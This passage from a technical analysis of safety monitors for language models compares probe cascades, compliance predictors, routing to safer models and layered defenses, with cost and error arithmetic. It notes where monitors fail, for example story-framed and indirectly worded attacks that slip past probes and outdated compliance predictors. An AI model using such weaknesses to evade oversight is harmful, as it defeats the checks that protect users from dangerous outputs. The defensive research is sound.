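The 10-token design nearly solves the length problem without long training prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

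Attacks written as stories remain a serious weakness. The chosen probe missed 42.5% of them, and Flash missed about half as many. Karne likewise found that harmful requests worded indirectly often get past monitors. The linear probe that uses the highest moving average of its scores missed only 14.2% of the story attacks, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

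### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Google DeepMind's researchers also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The monitor accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to Gemini to classify. Anthropic's system, by contrast, always runs the second classifier before it blocks an exchange.

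The researchers compared monitors using a combined error score that weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. In the main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) have lower combined error than every probe, including the chosen one (2.64%), although the researchers claim that their best probes outperform the language models. The probes' advantage is that they are more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than a language model.

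The cascade had a lower combined error than either the probe or Flash alone when it passed about 8% of prompts to Flash. Passing on more prompts than the best setting made the results worse, so the probe must have been right about some clear cases that Flash got wrong. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

The paper also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts cost the same to check, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending them all. The 8% and one-fiftieth figures therefore probably describe different settings, unless the prompts that reach Flash are unusually short.

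Google has put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini, and the researchers say their findings informed that work. They do not say that Google has deployed the cascade. Even if it has, the language model in the second step reads the same prompt as the probe and answers the same question, so it judges harm better but does not predict whether the monitored model will comply.

### OpenAI: a topic check, then a reasoning monitor

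OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-step monitor for dangerous biology. A fast classifier first checks only whether content concerns biology, not whether it is harmful. If the content concerns biology, a reasoning model determines which category in a written list of biological threats the reply falls into, if any, and whether the user may see it. The monitor scans the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final output.

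This division of labor avoids a problem Schwarz found in harm probes, which often reacted to dangerous subjects and flagged legitimate work on them. A topic classifier is supposed to react to the subject, and it can pass a vaccine researcher's question to the second step without blocking it.

OpenAI tested the two steps on different material:

| Step | What it must find | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
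|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology among all conversations | 96.0 | 73.7 |
| Reasoning monitor | Weapons help or risky dual-use help among other biology | 83.8 | 64.7 |

"Dual-use" help has legitimate purposes but could also help someone build a weapon. OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content in a sample designed to resemble real traffic. The reasoning monitor's sample was much harder, with borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The monitor's 83.8% recall on that sample is therefore probably lower than its recall on typical harmful content.

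Multiplying the two figures gives a recall of about 80%, but that isn't a reliable estimate for the whole system because the topic classifier's recall is for biology questions in general. An open request for help with a pathogen should be easier to recognize than the average biology question, and a disguised one could be harder.

In the same system card, biologists with red-teaming experience tried to extract dangerous information, and the model replied safely 87.9% of the time without any monitor. The other 12.1%, which the monitor would need to catch, correspond roughly to the prompts the model answered. If the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of those, about 2% of the attempts would still succeed. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI doesn't report the monitor's recall on those replies.

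Karne's finding that monitors do worse on prompts the model answers may not apply to the reasoning monitor, because Karne's monitors saw only the prompt. A useful answer usually has to contain the dangerous details, even when softer wording hides the purpose of the request.

### OpenAI's monitor in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger version of the same design that also covers cyberattacks. The first step now includes an updated text classifier and classifiers that read the model's activations. Any one of them can send content to the second step, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, the guard that caught the most answered requests in Karne's tests. OpenAI reports that this reasoning monitor performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5, an earlier model.

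For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds another set of activation classifiers, which it first deployed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. They run while the model works on its reply. If the activations suggest that the model "may be about to generate harmful content", the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then either resumes sending the text or keeps it blocked.

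Of the systems described here, this is the closest to a deployed compliance predictor. A forecast that the model is about to produce something harmful covers both questions at once, like the direct probe that Han and colleagues compared with their two-stage version. However, the forecast only triggers a pause, and the final decision depends on a check of what the model wrote. OpenAI doesn't explain how it labels the training examples, so the classifiers may have learned to predict compliance or may mostly recognize dangerous subjects.

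Using an uncertain forecast to trigger a pause is sensible, because the user only has to wait briefly if the second check corrects a false alarm.

SecureBio, an outside organization that works on biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. These figures combine the model's own refusals with blocks by the monitor, so they don't show how much the monitor contributed.

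### Why the companies may not need a forecast

None of the three companies explains why its cascade has no separate stage to predict from the prompt whether the model will comply. Their results suggest several possible reasons.

The simplest explanation is that the companies can read the model's reply. Cunningham and colleagues found that many reconstruction attacks became detectable only after the model began to answer. A monitor that made its final decision at the end of the prompt would miss that evidence.

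Predicting whether the model will comply would also save little computation. Anthropic's probe sends 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the final system refuses 0.05%, so about 99% of the exchanges that reach the second classifier turn out to be acceptable. Most are probably harmless questions that the model answers, and these would still need the second check. Even if one query in 1,000 were a weapons request that the model was going to refuse, skipping the second check for all of those would only reduce the share of traffic that gets it from 5.5% to 5.4%.

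OpenAI also has a use for flags on prompts that its models refuse. It expects people seeking biological weapons to probe a model repeatedly over weeks or months, and it bans users who ask for help with such weapons. Anthropic and Google may have similar uses for such flags.

A compliance predictor needs updating whenever the model changes. On one set of biological jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of prompts and Astra 97.3%. OpenAI built the test from attacks designed to defeat its earlier models, so the gap exaggerates the change in ordinary use. Still, a predictor fitted to Sol would predict compliance with almost all of these prompts, when Astra would refuse nearly all of them. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. A monitor that reads only text can classify a new model's replies without retraining, though it may still need new examples as attacks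 change.

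## Ways to combine the two stages, and what each costs

Once a monitor has an input score and a compliance score, it needs a rule for acting on them. The main rules differ in which prompts they stop, how much computation they need, and what happens to a user whose harmless prompt sets off the monitor.

| Rule | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| Input only | Blocks a prompt if the input score is above a threshold and ignores compliance |
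| Both high | Blocks a prompt if the input score and the compliance score are each above a threshold |
| Product | Multiplies the two scores and blocks the prompt if the result is above a threshold |
| Cascade | Runs the input classifier on every prompt, and a second check only on the prompts it flags |
| Routing | Sends flagged prompts to a safer model instead of blocking them |

A cascade whose second check is a compliance predictor stops the same prompts as the both-high rule with the same thresholds. The only difference is that the cascade doesn't run the predictor on prompts the input classifier has already cleared. The results are very different when the second check is a more accurate harm classifier, as in the deployed systems.

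### Two thresholds or one product

Suppose a prompt has an input score of 0.7 and a compliance score of 0.6. A both-high rule blocks the prompt if its thresholds are 0.5, since both scores are higher. The product rule that Han and colleagues use in SafeSwitch also has a threshold of 0.5, but it lets the prompt through because the product of the scores is 0.42.

Lowering the product threshold to 0.4 would catch this prompt, but it would also cause more false alarms. The model answers nearly all harmless prompts, so their compliance scores are close to 1 and the product is about equal to the input score. A harmless prompt with an input score of 0.45 would then set off the monitor.

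Raising the product rule's threshold to 0.9 leaves few false alarms, but the monitor misses more unsafe prompts. A prompt with an input score of 0.95 also needs a compliance score of about 0.95 before the monitor acts. With two separate thresholds, an operator could require an input score of 0.9 and a compliance score of only 0.3.

The product also ignores who pays for a mistake. Let p be the probability that a prompt is unsafe and c the probability that the model complies if it is. Let H be the cost of a harmful reply and F the cost of blocking a harmless prompt. If redundant flags cost nothing, blocking is worthwhile when

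p × c × H > (1 − p) × F,

which is the same as

p × c / (1 − p) > F / H.

A prompt with p = 0.45 and c = 0.98 and another with p = 0.95 and c = 0.46 both have a product of about 0.44, so the product rule treats them alike. But the left side of the last formula is 0.8 for the first prompt and 8.7 for the second. Blocking the first is worthwhile only if a harmful reply is at least 1.25 times as bad as a wrong refusal, while blocking the second is worthwhile even if a harmful reply is only about a ninth as bad. The second prompt is almost certainly unsafe, so blocking it would rarely wrongly refuse a user.

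This rule needs scores that match real frequencies, and classifier scores often don't. An operator who can't check whether they match is probably better off with two thresholds, tuned on prompts like those the service receives.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are unsafe. The target model would answer 100 of the unsafe prompts and refuse the other 900. The input classifier flags 90% of unsafe prompts, whether or not the model would answer them, and 1% of harmless ones. The compliance predictor predicts compliance for 85% of the unsafe prompts the model would answer, 10% of the unsafe prompts it would refuse, and 98% of harmless prompts. These rates also hold among the prompts the input classifier flags.

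The input classifier alone flags 1,890 prompts: 90 unsafe prompts that the model answers, 810 unsafe prompts that it refuses, and 990 harmless prompts. It misses 10 harmful replies. Also requiring a high compliance score reduces the flags to about 1,128 but misses 23.5 harmful replies on average.

The table gives these results and two variations. In the first, half of all prompts are unsafe and the rates are unchanged. In the second, the input classifier catches 26% of answered prompts, the recall Karne measured for Qwen3Guard on indirect requests.

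| Traffic and rule | All flags | Redundant flags | False alarms | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% unsafe, input only | 1,890 | 810 | 990 | 10 |
| 1% unsafe, both high | 1,128 | 81 | 970 | 23.5 |
| 50% unsafe, input only | 45,500 | 40,500 | 500 | 500 |
| 50% unsafe, both high | 8,365 | 4,050 | 490 | 1,175 |
| 1% unsafe, 26% recall on answered prompts, input only | 1,826 | 810 | 990 | 74 |
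| 1% unsafe, 26% recall on answered prompts, both high | 1,073 | 81 | 970 | 78 |

In the 1% case, the compliance predictor removes 729 of the 810 redundant flags but only 20 of the 990 false alarms. It leaves the other false alarms because it correctly predicts that the model would answer those harmless prompts. False alarms therefore rise from 52% to 86% of all flags. The monitor also misses more than twice as many harmful replies, because both scores must now be high enough for it to flag a prompt.

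Raising the input threshold would do better here than adding the compliance predictor. Suppose the input scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. If the operator drops the compliance predictor and raises the threshold until the classifier misses the same number of harmful replies (23.5), false alarms fall from 990 to about 190. Total flags fall to about 960, which is also lower than with both scores. Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, but an operator willing to miss 13.5 more harmful replies should check how much a stricter threshold would reduce false alarms and total flags before building a second stage.

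Replacing the compliance predictor with a better judge of harm also helps more. Suppose this judge confirms 95% of the flags on unsafe prompts and only 5% of the false alarms. The cascade would then raise about 905 flags, 50 of them false alarms, and miss 14.5 harmful replies. It would keep nearly all the redundant flags, but those do little harm.

### Why benchmarks flatter the design

Adding the compliance predictor cuts the number of flags by 82% when half the prompts are unsafe, as in many test sets, and by 40% when 1% are unsafe. Han and colleagues score their probes by counting a flag as correct only if the model answered the prompt. By that measure, precision rises from 10% to 46% when half the prompts are unsafe, and from 4.8% to 6.8% when 1% are.

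The compliance predictor is equally accurate in both cases, but it can remove redundant flags and not false alarms. A test set full of unsafe prompts produces mostly redundant flags, while ordinary traffic produces mostly false alarms. Developers should therefore report errors separately for answered, refused and harmless prompts, so that readers can work out how the design would perform on a different mix of traffic.

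The false-alarm rate may also change outside the test. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* describes an activation probe whose threshold was meant to flag 1% of a collection of general instructions. At that threshold, it flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in a jailbreak benchmark and 15% of those in a test of over-refusal. Both sets are harder than everyday traffic, but even a rise from 1% to 2% in the example would add 990 false alarms, more than the 762 flags the compliance predictor removes.

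In the last row of the table, the monitor misses 78 harmful replies, 74 of them because the input classifier failed to flag the prompt, although the classifier catches about 84% of all unsafe prompts.

These counts exclude harmful replies to innocent prompts, which every rule in the list lets through. Catching them requires checking the reply itself.

### The cost of a cascade

Let c₁ be the cost of the first check, c₂ the cost of the second, and q the share of prompts that reach the second. The expected cost per prompt is

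c₁ + q × c₂.

The two-classifier cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built provides a rough test of the formula. With rounded inputs, the formula predicts that the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share they report. But their overall savings imply that the cascade used about 56% as much compute as the updated large classifier alone, so it saved less than the formula predicts.

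A cascade saves money as long as q is less than 1 − c₁/c₂. If the first check costs a third as much as the second, it can pass on up to two-thirds of traffic before the cascade stops saving money. But lowering q cannot reduce the cost below c₁, so after a certain point only a cheaper first check helps. This is why replacing the small classifier with a probe made such a difference in Anthropic's system.

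The table applies the formula to several set-ups. One unit is the compute needed to run a guard model on one prompt. A probe uses one ten-thousandth of a unit, based on the ratio that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives for probes and language models. The 1.9% is the share of prompts flagged in the worked example.

| Set-up | Cost per 100 prompts | Who waits |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on every prompt | 0.01 | Almost nobody |
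| Guard model on every prompt | 100 | Everyone, unless the guard runs alongside the target model |
| Small guard on every prompt, large guard on 10% | 43 | Everyone briefly, and 10% for longer |
| Probe on every prompt, guard model on 1.9% | 1.9 | 1.9% of users |
| Probe on every prompt, compliance probe three tokens later on 1.9% | 0.01 | 1.9% of users, for three tokens |

The first check must use little compute and also clear most traffic. A compliance probe uses little compute, but it would be useless as the first check because it predicts "will comply" for 97% of all prompts in the example, so nearly all of them would go on to the second check.

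Starting with a probe also helps when the second check is a general-purpose language model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that the combination typically performed as well as the language model alone, at a half to a third of the cost. The exception was the largest model tested, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, which did better alone. The probe must have filtered out some cases that this model would have judged correctly.

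The value of q depends on who is using the service. In the example, it is 1.9% when 1% of prompts are unsafe and 45.5% when half are. Someone who floods the service with suspicious prompts could therefore make the monitor much more expensive to run, or create a long queue for the second check. An operator who plans capacity from an average month should add spare capacity for such surges.

How much a monitor's cost matters also depends on the cost of the target model. Google DeepMind researchers note that monitoring every exchange with a language model as capable as the target could double the total cost. Anthropic's original pair of classifiers added about 23% to the cost of running the target model. Cunningham and colleagues' final system costs 3.5% as much as the pair of classifiers they compared it with, so it would add less than 1% if that pair also added 23%.

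### Delay for the user

The formula also gives the average added delay, but that average can be misleading. In Cai and colleagues' tests of draft models, a guard model with 8 billion parameters took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to check a prompt. If 1.9% of prompts go to such a guard, the average added delay is about 7 milliseconds, but those prompts are each delayed by 0.3 to 0.4 seconds and the rest aren't delayed at all.

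A guard that reads only the prompt can start at the same time as the target model. It then delays the response only if it finishes after the target model has produced its first words. Running both at once removes much of the delay but none of the computation, and the target model's work is wasted whenever the guard blocks the prompt.

Waiting for the start of the reply usually takes less time than running a guard. At 50 tokens per second, the three tokens SafeSwitch uses take 60 milliseconds. Han and colleagues run both probes on all traffic, but a cascade would need to hold back tokens only for prompts with a high input score. This would save almost no computation, since both probes use very little, but 98% of users would see the first words of the reply without delay.

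The delay would be far longer for a reasoning model that shows its chain of thought to the user, if the predictor has to read half of it first.

### Sending flagged prompts to a safer model

The remaining option is to change which model replies. *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* (Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the original model for prompts that look safe and a safety-trained version for the rest. The safer version is Mistral-7B fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights alone. It was trained on WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, about half of them written as jailbreaks.

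The adapter reduced unsafe replies on WildJailbreak's test set from 50% to 3%, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers varied the fraction of the adapter's weights they added, from none to all. As the fraction increased, safety gradually rose and exam scores gradually fell, so no setting avoided the trade-off. They therefore argue for switching between two versions instead of looking for one compromise.

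They then compared ways to decide which prompts to send to the safer version. The last two detectors in the table are small networks that take Mistral's activations as input and were trained on WildJailbreak.

| Detector | Unsafe prompts caught (%) | Exam questions flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 56 | 1 |
| Mistral, asked whether the prompt is safe | 84 | 2 |
| Small network reading the last token | 87 | 1 |
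| Small transformer reading every token | 95 | 15 |

The second row shows another model that recognizes harm and complies anyway. Mistral identified 84% of the unsafe prompts when asked, yet half of its own replies were unsafe. If both figures cover the same prompts, then for at least 34% of them Mistral both identified the prompt as unsafe and gave an unsafe reply.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested the detectors and the safer model separately, never together, but a rough estimate of the combined result is possible for the network that reads the last token. If this detector's misses are unrelated to which prompts Mistral answers, the combined system would give unsafe replies to about 9% of the test prompts: 3% of the 87% that the detector catches plus 50% of the 13% that it misses. If Mistral answers every prompt that the detector misses, the figure would be about 16%. Karne's results suggest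 that the true figure is between the two, because monitors tend to miss the prompts that models answer.

The detector's false-alarm rate is also likely to be higher than 1% in practice. The test used exam questions, which look nothing like jailbreaks, and included no harmless questions with alarming words.

Routing is still attractive because a false alarm doesn't have to end in a refusal. In the worked example, all 990 harmless prompts that the input classifier flags would go to a safer model that can answer them, perhaps a little less well. How much this helps depends on how often the safer model refuses harmless prompts, which the exam score doesn't measure. If it refused 10% of them, 99 prompts would go unanswered instead of 990.

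However, the safer model can also fail. If it complied with 3 of every 50 flagged prompts that the original would have answered, about 5 more harmful replies would reach users. The total would be 15, still fewer than the 23.5 under the both-high rule.

Routing also takes more computation than SafeSwitch's refusal head, which reuses the activations from prefill. An adapter changes the model's layers, so the safer version has to process the flagged prompt again from the beginning. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that probes worked well from about the middle layer of Mistral. A monitor could therefore stop prefill there and switch models, which would waste about half a pass instead of a whole one.

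### Layers that fail on the same prompts

The target model's own refusal is a layer of defense as well. A harmful reply reaches the user only if the monitor misses the prompt and the model complies. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the formula for two such layers. If they let through shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks on their own, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ),

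where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With ρ = 0 the failures simply multiply, which is the usual argument for adding layers.

Karne's figures for indirect requests show that the two stages' failures can be far from independent. Gemma answered 53% of the requests and the linear probe missed 57%. If these failures were independent, 30% of the requests would get past both, but 42% did, a correlation of about 0.47. With gpt-oss-safeguard in place of the probe, the correlation is only about 0.08. An operator could use this correlation to choose an input classifier, since the best one for a given model is accurate on its own and has failures that aren't correlated with the model's.

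Monitors' failures also tend to be at least slightly correlated. Fifteen of Karne's 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent. When all seven monitors were held to a combined 1% false-alarm rate, they missed 184 of the 344 requests that the model answered only in softer wording, more than the best monitor missed alone.

Two defenses can fail on the same requests even if they work differently, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven defenses around Vicuna-7B, a model from 2023, with attacks tuned to each defense. Most pairs of defenses failed on many of the same harmful requests, but no pair overlapped measurably more than two runs of the same attack did against the model with no defense. Differences in difficulty between requests accounted for about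 71% of the overlap between defenses.

In the same experiments, estimates based on testing each layer separately were too optimistic. They predicted that 47% of attacks would succeed against six of the defenses combined, but 57% did. They also predicted that all seven together would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but the actual figure was 83%. Some of the defenses rewrite the prompt or add instructions, which changes what the other layers receive. Two probes that only read activations shouldn't interfere in this way, but a refusal head or a safer model could, so an operator should test the complete system.

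On a second target model, Llama 2, a probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but most of its flags were redundant. The model would have refused nearly all of the blocked prompts anyway, so attacks succeeded about as often with the probe as without it.

Layers of different kinds may fail more independently than layers of the same kind. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for monitors that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. Of 560 actions that the monitors should have blocked, two language-model judges each missed 10.5%. 5.2% of the actions were missed by both judges, compared with about 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% were missed by both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

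Yang expresses this as a number of layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. Two independent layers score 2, the two judges about 1.3, and the rules with the judge about 2.1.

A layer's accuracy alone was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. An extra set of rules reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. The measurements used fixed test cases, and nobody was trying to evade the monitors. Anyone who knows fixed rules can easily evade them, and on one outside set of actions the rules missed more than half even without an attacker.

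By contrast, shared misses reduce the total number of misses when the monitor acts only if both scores are high. In the worked example, if the misses of the input classifier and the compliance predictor overlapped completely, the both-high rule would miss 15 harmful replies instead of 23.5, which is still more than the 10 that the input classifier misses alone.

### Keeping the second stage up to date

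Han and colleagues describe their probes as specific to one model. When the developer changes the model, the activations change, and both probes may need refitting. The developer can reuse the input probe's labels, because changing the model doesn't change which prompts are unsafe. Refitting the compliance probe takes more work, because its labels come from the old model's replies. The developer has to collect new replies to thousands of prompts and judge each one.

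An out-of-date compliance predictor can be worse than none. Suppose an update in the worked example leads the model to answer 300 of the 900 unsafe prompts it used to refuse. If the input classifier still works as before, it catches 270 of them. The old compliance predictor still predicts refusal for 90% of those, so the both-high rule blocks only 27. The monitor now misses about 297 of 400 harmful replies, compared with 40 for the input classifier alone.

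An update in the other direction does much less damage. If the new model refuses all 1,000 unsafe prompts, the old predictor only raises some redundant flags. It therefore makes sense to turn off the compliance requirement after every update until the predictor is refitted.

An operator can also watch for this problem between updates by running a guard on the replies to prompts that the input classifier flagged but the compliance predictor released. In the example, there are about 762 of these prompts per 100,000, so the guard would take little compute. It would show when the model starts answering prompts that the predictor expected it to refuse. It could also stop some of the harmful replies if the service holds them until the check is done.

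### Which rule suits which purpose

The decision to block a prompt should be based on the input classifier alone, or on a better judge of harm that reviews the prompts the classifier flags. Requiring a high compliance score before blocking mainly avoids blocking prompts that the model would have refused anyway, which helps users little, and it lets more harmful replies through. Routing is a good alternative for a service that handles many legitimate questions on sensitive subjects, because the people asking them can still get an answer.

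Human review is different because every flag, even a redundant one, takes a reviewer's time. In the example, the both-high rule would reduce the number of prompts to review from 1,890 to 1,128, and ranking prompts by the product of the two scores could put the most urgent cases first. But most reviews happen after the model has replied, when a guard that labels refusals can detect whether it complied, so a prediction is unnecessary. A compliance predictor is useful mainly when the reply has to wait for the reviewer.

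An operator also has to decide what happens after a flag if no reviewer is available. One of Yang's judges sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to human review instead of blocking them. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether those 47 counted as catches or misses.

For logging, the monitor should record every prompt with a high input score, whatever its compliance score, and store the compliance score beside it. This keeps refused requests in the log, which helps the operator identify people who try repeatedly. The operator can also compare the stored compliance scores with the model's actual replies, which is necessary for refitting.

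Redundant flags are useful when refusals should be explained. SafeSwitch's refusal head gives reasons more often than the original model does, but the product rule turns it on only when the model seems likely to comply. If the model was going to refuse anyway, the user still gets the original refusal, which may be a single unhelpful sentence. If the input score alone controlled the refusal head, 810 of the 900 refused prompts in the example would get a refusal from that head, compared with 81 under the both-high rule. The number of harmless prompts affected would rise only from 970 to 990.
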